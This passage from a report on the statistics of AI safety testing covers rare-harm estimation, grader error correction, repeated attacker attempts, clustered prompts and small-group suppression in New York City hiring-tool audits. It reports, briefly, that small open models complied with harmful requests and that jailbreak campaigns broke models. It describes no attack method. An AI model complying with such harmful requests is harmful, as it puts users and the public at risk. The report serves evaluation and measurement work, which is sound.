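Newer methods let testers stop at any time. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them through a gambler who bets against a hypothesis, such as "this model's failure rate is at least 0.5%." The bets are fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it, however often the gambler checks the total. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this approach to audits where testers also choose new cases based on earlier results. Human attackers usually work this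 way, which a fixed list of prompts doesn't capture.

### Harms too rare to test by sampling

The biological weapons target described earlier allowed one useful answer in 3,650 requests. To confirm a rate that low at 95% confidence, the developer would need to run about 10,900 prompts without getting a useful answer. A computer could run them in a day, but writing 10,900 independent requests that resemble those of real attackers would be much harder. Confirming a failure rate of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million prompts without a failure.

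Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit for a benchmark. If the unsafe failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, passing every trial lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by less than half. She doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates well. For risks that might be, she recommends relying on other kinds of evidence rather than ever larger benchmarks.

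One alternative is to make the harmful behavior more common and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often. They then weight each harmful response from the altered model by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful response half the time, and each such response is 5,000 times less likely from the original. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

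With this method, known as importance sampling, Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary testing needed 10 to 20 times as many. Testing for rare failures is necessary because they were widespread in the small open-weight models the team tested. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests when asked once, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

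The method has limits as a basis for a pass. Testers need access to the model's internals, which most outsiders don't have for closed models. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which gives little evidence that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of one request, and they found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where testers can't check an estimate by ordinary sampling.

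Testers can also extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a smaller test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated each prompt's probability of producing harmful information, fitted a trend to the ten highest values, and used it to forecast the highest probability in a larger set of prompts. The tests used 100 to 1,000 prompts, and the forecasts covered sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

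A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is too inaccurate for a pass criterion with a narrow margin, but it could warn a developer of a problem that didn't show up in a clean test. The ten highest values can vary a lot from one test to another. Jones and colleagues also assume that the prompts in the test and in real use come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers.

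Testers can measure each step of a long task separately. In a test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, two early Gemini models each attempted each of a task's four steps ten times, starting every step from a prepared position, and failed every attempt. If a model had instead failed 40 attempts at the whole task, the upper bound on its success rate would be 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. Ten failures at each of the four steps lower the bound for completing all four in a row to 0.006%, if the steps' chances of success multiply.

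Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the risk from repeated attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure, as well as on this figure. They used the same record to calculate how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Many real tasks let an agent save its work, so a developer that assumed a full restart could greatly understate the risk.

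The calculation also assumes, without the test checking it, that the agent succeeds from prepared positions at least as often as it would in real use, whatever had happened before. If one hidden skill lets an agent complete all four steps, its chance of finishing the task is close to its chance of finishing one step, and multiplying the probabilities gives far too low a figure.

A better attack can also replace a larger sample. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much, if an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. But if the campaign would break an acceptable model 85% of the time, a failed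 campaign would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

The percentages in this example are illustrative. To estimate the real ones, a developer would have to run the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on one known to be acceptable. Kaur writes that developers routinely build suitable unsafe models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against these models. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt in response to earlier answers.

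### When real use differs from the test

These bounds apply only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model passes all 2,995 prompts in an English test, so its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.1%. If 20% of real harmful requests are in other languages and the model complies with half of those, its overall failure rate is at least 10%. Adding more English prompts to the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

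To measure the mismatch, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but they weren't designed to. They could still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

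The same limit applies to capability tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. A confidence bound applies only to the model's success rate under the tester's conditions, and someone with better tools or a better method might get much more out of the same model.

A developer can apply a bound to real use only by assuming something about how real requests differ from test prompts. The safety margin described earlier, which halves the target to 0.25%, raises the number of clean prompts needed from 598 to 1,197. This margin is enough if real requests cause failures at most twice as often as test prompts do, but only monitoring after release can show whether they stay within that limit.

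## Counting failures: graders, repeated runs and related prompts

The bounds in the last section treat the number of failures as known and each prompt as separate evidence. In practice, graders make mistakes, a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and prompts can be similar to one another.

### How grader errors change the count

A grader can miss a harmful response or flag a safe one. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it labels safe. The failure rate it reports is therefore, on average:

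reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose Model B's true failure rate is 0.6%, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses. On average, a test with 3,000 prompts would produce these results:

| Response | Number | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 16.2 |
| Safe | 2,982 | 14.9 |
| Total | 3,000 | 31.1 |

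The reported rate is 1.04%, and nearly half of the flagged responses are false alarms. A developer who compared this rate with a careful human count of Model A's 30 failures would wrongly conclude that Model B was no safer.

False alarms matter so much here because safe responses outnumber harmful ones 166 to 1. Even a model that never failed would receive about 15 flags, so it would meet the developer's limit of 14 only about half the time.

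A larger test wouldn't solve this problem, because more prompts reduce the effect of chance but leave the average error unchanged. MLCommons says that AILuminate has enough prompts to limit the impact of false judgments. But on its 12,000 prompts, this grader would flag a perfect model about 60 times, five times as often as the top grade allows.

### How accurate safety graders are

Real graders can be much worse. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared a GPT-5 grader with human labels for 1,250 responses, each checked for four kinds of harm, for a total of 5,000 decisions. People found harm in 146 cases, or 2.9%. The grader caught 70 of these, missed 76 and raised 233 false alarms, so it would have reported a harm rate of 6.1%.

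That grader was right about 94% of the time, and most of the errors it made involved educational explanations or words that often appear in harmful text. A grader that called everything safe would have been right 97% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a grader when failures are rare.

A DeepSeek grader in the same comparison missed two-thirds of the harmful cases but would still have reported a rate of about 2.4%, close to the true rate, because its false alarms happened to offset most of the misses. These errors might not have balanced for a safer or more dangerous model.

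False-alarm rates also vary widely between graders. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models as graders of conversations with AI companions. The share of harmless conversations that a grader flagged ranged from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23%.

Jailbreaks make grading harder because they often produce encoded text or stories. The graders that Maple and colleagues chose for their jailbreak benchmark missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If these error rates applied to every response, two models with true failure rates of 2% and 4% would have reported rates of 38.8% and 39.7%, which are nearly the same even though one model fails twice as often as the other.

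Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute rates as precise, but they consider their graders stable enough for comparisons with a reference system. They expect the comparison to remove some of the error. As with AILuminate's ratios, however, false alarms common to both systems don't cancel out.

Some of these false alarms result from a deliberate choice. MLCommons designed its original graders to miss as few violations as possible, and *AILuminate* (2025) gives the rarity of violations as a reason. This makes sense if people review the flagged responses, but without that review, the rarity of violations is a reason to worry more about false alarms.

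Published error rates also need careful reading, because they may not use the usual denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% for its grader, but both are shares of all 270 responses that people checked. The other published figures imply that about 195 of those responses were harmful and 75 were safe. The grader missed 26 of the harmful responses and flagged 10 of the safe ones, so it was wrong on about 13% of each group.

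Graders can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had two graders label about 35,000 responses from two small open models as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. The graders agreed 89% of the time, but one found full compliance in 5.6% of responses and the other in 8.3%. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the first grader labeled 5.9% of responses full compliance and 10.9% partial answers. The model's failure rate was therefore either 5.9% or 16.8%, depending on whether partial answers count as failures.

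### Correcting the count

A developer that knows both of its grader's error rates can work backwards to the true failure rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Model B, this is (0.0104 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.6%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and shows that an uncorrected grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this grader, missed failures and false alarms cancel out at a true failure rate of about 4.8%.

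Developers have to estimate the grader's error rates from a calibration set, which contains responses that people and the grader have both labeled. Lee and colleagues widen the confidence interval to allow for mistakes in these estimates. With a calibration set of 100 harmful and 1,000 safe responses, the 95% interval for Model B would run from 0 to about 1.2%, which is too wide to decide whether the model meets a 0.5% target.

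Nearly all the uncertainty from the calibration set comes from the false-alarm rate. If the developer's estimate of that rate is off by 0.3 percentage points, the corrected failure rate will be off by slightly more. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten responses of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining human labels.

When failures are this rare, it is easier to have people check every flagged response. They would read about 31 responses from Model B and confirm about 16 as failures. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 gives about 18, the true number. The developer no longer needs to know the false-alarm rate, but it still has to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

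A random sample is a poor way to check an automated grader when failures are rare. A representative sample of 500 responses from Model B would contain only about three failures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, but its guidance is mainly for capability tests and excludes refusal testing.

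The developer could instead collect 100 known failures, perhaps from a model trained to comply with harmful requests. If the grader caught 90 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be about 82% to 95%. Dividing the 16 confirmed failures by those two figures gives an estimated total of 17 to 20, before allowing for uncertainty from the sampling of prompts. This works only if the grader catches the same share of Model B's failures, which may be subtler.

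*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one calibration set for several models requires the same assumption. The assumption may also fail across types of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), AI graders were better at identifying explicit violence than unsafe financial advice. A correction based on the average error could make the results for both categories less accurate.

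No correction can make up for a very poor grader. The formula assumes that the grader flags harmful responses more often than safe ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. If it does so only slightly more often, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the reported rate become large errors in the corrected rate. With the error rates that Maple and colleagues published, the correction would more than double any sampling error.

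### When the same prompt gets different answers

A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, the responses to 18% to 28% of prompts did not all get the same label.

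Some of this variation came from the grader, which assigned different labels to 3.6% of the pairs of identical responses that one of the models gave to the same prompt. Some also came from the distinction between partial and full answers. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the average share of prompts with mixed results fell from 25% to 18% if partial answers counted as unsafe, and to 11% if they counted as safe.

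Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between runs at this setting. Changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out, so overall results were more stable than individual verdicts. Variation can remain because servers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change one word and then everything after it. A developer that tests at zero but deploys the model at a higher temperature may also miss failures that customers will see.

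Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the prompt's most common label 92.5% of the time, and three responses raised this to 95.1%. Repeated responses help in reaching a verdict on each prompt, but the most common label is a misleading measure of risk. For example, a model that answers a dangerous request 6 times in 20 has a 30% failure rate, even though its most common response is a refusal.

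A developer with enough independent prompts can estimate the average failure rate by running each prompt once. The ordinary confidence interval already accounts for chance variation in the results.

Repeated runs matter more for AI agents, because an early difference can change every later step of a long task and because the tests often contain few tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on 500 software problems, running each of 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the number of runs each agent would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 0.05 significance level.

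| Difference to detect | Lowest variation observed | Median variation | Highest variation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 percentage points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 percentage points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 percentage points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Thirty-six runs of 500 problems would mean 18,000 attempts per agent. The exact numbers don't carry over to a harm test with a 0.6% failure rate, because results vary much less between runs when almost every response is safe. A developer would need to measure the variation in its own test. More runs make the result more precise for these 500 problems, but don't show whether the problems represent real work.

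### When attackers can try again

An attacker who can repeat a request needs only one harmful answer. Larsen found 454 prompt-model pairs in which the model fully complied at least once in 20 attempts. For the median pair, an attacker could expect to succeed in about two attempts. The models were all small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

A developer worried about persistent attackers could count a prompt as a failure if any of, say, 100 responses is harmful. But this also gives the grader 100 chances to flag a safe response by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe responses, independently each time, about 39% of prompts with only safe responses would count as failures.

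*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the choice of grader can matter. A model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each. A grader that looked for refusal phrases found at least one apparent success for every request. Two other graders found one for 80% and 50% of requests, respectively, and manual inspection found one for about 42%. People should therefore check the flagged responses before a developer counts one success in 100 attempts as a failure by the model.

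### Related prompts

Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 88% of the problems at least once in five attempts. It solved 52.9%, because its successes were concentrated on the same problems.

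The same thing happens when testers write many versions of one harmful request. If a model refuses the first version, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of prompts in each cluster (a group of related prompts), and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The effective sample size is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect.

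Suppose the developer in the invented example had written 25 versions of each of 120 basic requests, instead of 3,000 independent prompts. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The 3,000 prompts would carry as much information as about 882 independent ones.

| Correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
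| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.02 | 1.48 | 2,027 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 882 | 0.34% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 231 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 25 | 120 | 2.5% |

A correlation of 0.1 is strong when failures are rare. If Model B failed on one version of a request, it would have about a 10.5% chance of failing on another, compared with 0.6% for prompts in general. The comparison with Model A would also be much weaker, because the gap between the two models would shrink from 1.74 standard errors to 0.94 if both sets of results had this correlation.

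A developer can estimate the correlation from earlier tests, but not from a test in which the model never fails. In that case, the developer could make a cautious assumption or treat each cluster as a single trial.

When there are enough failures, testers can calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which studied reviews of scientific papers, combined this with the grader correction. The researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept all the comparisons from each paper together, redrew the grader's error rates to reflect the uncertainty in those rates, and applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The US standards agency NIST has demonstrated another approach, a statistical model that estimates each test item's difficulty and separates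 the sources of variation.

### Prompts or responses?

A test result needs a clear unit. For example, Gizmodo reported that in an early test of Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, the company gave the model 328 harmful prompts and got a harmful response in four cases. That is a failure rate of 1.2% if each prompt counts once.

Suppose the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. If each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, the failure rate per response would be 4 in 1,640, or 0.24%. If all five responses to those prompts were harmful, it would be 20 in 1,640, or 1.2%. Four of 328 prompts would have produced harmful responses in both cases, but only the first case would meet a 0.5% target for the rate per response.

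The larger total would also overstate how much information the test provided. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, 1,640 responses would provide as much information as about 547 independent ones.

### What to fix before testing

The developer should first choose the trial unit, meaning what counts as one success or failure. One response to one prompt is a sensible unit for estimating everyday harm, but a prompt with a fixed number of attempts is better for persistent attackers. Kaur lists the trial unit beside the number of trials for each procedure she compares, which makes it harder to mistake 100 responses to one prompt for 100 independent tests.

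The number of runs per prompt should depend on that choice. A developer that can collect 3,000 responses could run 3,000 independent prompts once or 600 prompts five times each. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the second plan would have an effective sample size of only 1,000, and more runs of the same 600 prompts could not raise it above 1,200. For estimating an average failure rate, adding prompts is therefore better than repeating them, unless good prompts are hard to write.

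The developer also needs to specify the grader's version, how partial answers are treated, and a plan for auditing the labels. The plan should allow for human mistakes. In an audit for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabeled all 84 responses on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either earlier label. They agreed with the grader on 18, including 16 of the 74 responses that the first human label had marked as failures and the grader had not.

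These reviewers checked only the responses on which the grader and the first person disagreed, so they could lower the grader's apparent error rate but could not find responses that both had mislabeled. A fairer audit would also include some responses on which the two agreed.

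## Small groups: minimum sizes and suppressed results

A test of 3,000 prompts may include only 100 in one language, and an employer with thousands of applicants may have only a few dozen from one ethnic group. Testers sometimes set a minimum group size and withhold the result for any group below it, a practice called suppression. School accountability rules in the United States do the same with small groups of pupils.

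### Two reasons to withhold a result

Small groups produce unreliable figures. If a model fails on 1 of 10 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Withholding the figure prevents readers from concluding that the model fails 10% of the time.

The other reason is privacy. New York City's audit rule for hiring software, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit," where 75% of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median. If the man who scored below it knew his own result, he would also know that the other three scored above it. If the figure were 0% or 100%, anyone who knew that one of these men had applied would learn whether he scored above the median.

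Unreliable figures and privacy risks need different rules. A figure's reliability depends on the number of cases and the question it has to answer, and a tester can deal with an unreliable figure by publishing its uncertainty interval. An interval doesn't protect anyone's privacy, because readers can still see the count. A privacy rule has to set a minimum number of people, regardless of their share of the total, and stop readers from working out hidden figures from the published ones. Privacy can justify suppressing results from real conversations, but not results from prompts that a developer wrote for a test, since those contain nobody's personal information.

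### A minimum size of 150

In the invented example, Model B failed on 5 of 100 Hindi prompts. The 95% interval for its failure rate in Hindi is about 1.6% to 11.3%, which is wide but entirely above the 0.5% target. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would fail on five or more of 100 prompts in only about one in 6,000 tests. If the developer published results only for groups with at least 150 prompts, it would withhold this result, which is one of the clearest in the test.

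It takes far fewer prompts to show that a failure rate is high than to show that it is low, so a single minimum doesn't suit both purposes. Three failures in 100 prompts are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a rate is above 0.5%, but showing that it is below 0.5% takes at least 598 prompts. A minimum of 150 would suppress the first result, yet it would allow publication of results for a language with 150 prompts and no failures, even though that language's true failure rate could be as high as 2%.

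A developer that tests many languages has to allow for chance. If it ran 100 prompts in each of 50 languages, and the model's true failure rate was 0.5% in all of them, at least one language would have three or more failures about half the time. But any language would have five or more in less than 1% of such tests, so the Hindi result would still stand out.

Withholding a group's result is a separate decision from leaving the group out of the total, and the second can change the verdict:

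| Hindi prompts | Failures | Prompts | Failure rate | Verdict at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included in the total | 18 | 3,000 | 0.60% | Fail |
| Left out of the total | 13 | 2,900 | 0.45% | Pass |

A group's small size is not a reason to leave its results out of the total. Five failures in Hindi count as much toward Model B's overall failure rate as five in English, and the total is reliable enough to publish with them included.

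If the developer keeps the Hindi prompts in the total and publishes the English and Spanish results, readers can work out the Hindi result by subtraction. It is 18 − 9 − 4 = 5 failures in 3,000 − 2,400 − 500 = 100 prompts. This makes suppression pointless but does no damage if the aim is only to keep unreliable figures out of sight, whereas a rule meant to protect privacy has failed. The usual remedy is to withhold a second group. If the developer also withheld the Spanish result, readers would know only that the two languages together had 9 failures in 600 prompts, but Spanish speakers would lose a result based on 500 prompts.

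A minimum can also apply to the test itself. China's standard recommends at least 20 test questions for some risks. That is too few to establish much, because a model that passes all 20 could still have a failure rate of 14%. But a minimum for testing at least requires someone to collect more data, while a developer can avoid reporting a group's results under a reporting minimum by collecting little data on that group.

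### New York City's rule for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 5, 2023, contains a reporting threshold that applies to real AI systems. The law bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year.

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The rule illustrates the calculation with an example that includes these groups:

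| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The 41 Native American applicants are 1.6% of about 2,580 people, so the auditor could omit their ratio. The published summary would still have to justify the omission and state the number of applicants and their selection rate. A reader could then calculate the missing ratio by dividing 44% by 52%, so the rule does not protect privacy.

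The law also sets no pass mark. Employers must publish a summary of the audit, but they don't have to act on it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results." An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

An employer that publishes a low impact ratio to comply with New York City's law might still break other laws. US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, under which they generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer has discriminated. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes that the federal employment agency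 withdrew its guidance on AI and discrimination in 2025, but that federal discrimination law still covers automated hiring. In December 2025, New York State wrote into law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. A low ratio published under the city's law could thus help someone sue the employer under the state's.

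### What employers have published

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports. Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other 373 broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is withholding a bad result.

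The 18 reports included 13 distinct ones, which contained 386 impact ratios. Only nine of those ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If so, the published ratios make hiring tools look fairer than they are. An unposted audit is also much harder to detect than a missing row in a table.

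Employers omitted 20% of impact ratios because of the 2% rule, mostly for Indigenous groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) also found that ratios for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives were often missing in a larger collection of 116 audits.

In that collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The conflict with the earlier finding is smaller than it seems, because Wright and colleagues counted ratios and Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. An audit with 30 ratios is included in the 53% even if only one of them is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, which involve more and smaller groups than comparisons between men and women. Either real discrimination or chance could explain this pattern.

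Missing data makes small groups harder to judge. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the missing applicants belonged to one group and the tool had selected either all or none of them. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in proportion to the applicants whose group was known, the figure fell to 28%.

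The city's example shows why this matters most for small groups. It mentions 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all of them were Native American, that group's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78. If only four were, which would be a proportionate share, the ratio could still be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.95, so their results could put the group above or below 0.8.

The city bars auditors from filling these gaps with race data inferred from names or other information. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) offers some support for allowing it. In simulations, sampling error was usually a bigger problem than the bias from uncertain group labels, and the paper predicts the same for groups that make up less than 1% of a sample. But crude inference would work badly for such groups. If 0.2% of applicants were American Indian and software wrongly assigned 1% of everyone else to that group,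 at least 83% of the people assigned to it would be misclassified.

The city has also enforced the law weakly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the state comptroller. The city's consumer agency had found one problem in the 32 posted audits it checked, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

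### The dispute over the 2% rule

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, argue that the law "systematically excludes" several racial groups and that the city should remove the 2% rule. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells audit software. In their census table, American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 0.2% of New Yorkers, and Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders about 0.04%. An audit whose applicants resembled the city's population could therefore omit both groups every year.

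Auditors may omit the ratio for a small group but don't have to, and they must still publish its selection rate if they do. The omitted ratios that Wright and colleagues counted suggest that auditors use this option routinely. Splitting groups brings more of them under the 2% limit. People of two or more races are more than 3% of the city's population, but the men and the women in that group are each below 2%, so an auditor could report a ratio for the whole group and omit the separate ratios for men and women.

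Wright and colleagues report that the city adopted the rule in response to concerns about low statistical power, which makes ratios for tiny groups too noisy to mean anything. The concern is sound, but a percentage threshold is a poor way to address it, because the reliability of a group's figure depends on the number of people in the group and hardly at all on its share of the total.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for jobs through one tool. An auditor could omit any group with fewer than 2,000 members. If the tool selected 40% of a group just under that size and 50% of everyone else, the confidence interval for the group's selection rate would be only about 38% to 42%, so there would be no statistical reason to omit the group.

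In the example with four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, there are only 168 applicants in total, so the four men make up 2.4% of them. The auditor must therefore report their ratio, even though the city's other example allows an auditor to omit a group of 41.

A percentage rule would work just as badly for Model B. The Hindi prompts are 3.3% of the test, so the developer would have to report the Hindi result. If the developer added 3,000 English prompts, Hindi's share would fall to 1.7% and the developer could omit the result, despite knowing as much about the model's performance in Hindi as before.

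### Noise in the four-fifths rule

Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants in a large group. If it selects four people from a group of ten, the impact ratio is 0.8 and the tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but selecting one fewer lowers the ratio to 0.6 and the tool appears to violate it.

The next table shows how often chance would make a fair tool look unfair or an unfair tool look fair. The fair tool has a true selection rate of 50% for both groups. The unfair tool has true selection rates of 50% for the larger group and 30% for the smaller one, a ratio of 0.6.

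| People in the smaller group | Fair tool falls below 0.8 | Unfair tool reaches 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 16% |
| 100 | 2% | 2% |

With ten people the rule is unreliable in both directions, and with 100 it works well for a difference this large. If the only choice is to publish a bare ratio or nothing, these figures support a minimum somewhere between 30 and 100 people, not 2,000.

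A fair tool is more likely to fail an audit that covers several small groups. With five groups of ten, at least one would fall below 0.8 about 61% of the time.

Small groups can also distort other groups' results, because the group with the highest selection rate becomes the standard for the rest. In the city's "culture fit" example, Hispanic applicants have the highest rate, 64%, and Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.78. Five of the eight Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants scored above the median. If six had, their rate would have been the highest, at 75%, and the ratio for Black applicants would have fallen to 0.67 even if Black applicants' scores hadn't changed.

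Auditors seem to disagree about whether to use small groups as the comparison group. By the city's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for comparison.

### How small groups inflate disparities

Chance creates gaps between groups' observed rates even when their true rates are the same, and these gaps tend to be larger in smaller groups. If five groups of 25 people all had a true selection rate of 50%, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 23 percentage points on average. With 2,500 people in each group, the average gap would be about 2 points.

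*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summary measures of disparity have this upward bias. A developer might therefore try to correct a disparity that is negligible or doesn't exist. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem. The resulting intervals are based on a measure that is already too high, so they miss the true disparity more often than they should. The paper also argues against the usual remedy of dropping small groups, because this can further marginalize the people in them.

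One correction subtracts the variation that chance would produce. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives it in this form:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance between groups − average sampling variance

Suppose a tool selects 10, 11, 13, 14 and 17 people from five groups of 25. The selection rates run from 40% to 68%, and the lowest impact ratio is 0.59. The variance of these rates is 0.0120, a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Subtracting the average sampling variance of 0.0100 leaves 0.0020, a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so chance probably accounts for most of the apparent disparity.

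If the answer is negative, testers usually report zero. The correction also has a large margin of error when there are only a few groups. It gives a better estimate of how much groups differ in general, but it doesn't identify which group is worse off, which a member of the group with the 40% rate would want to know.

### Publishing the figure with its interval

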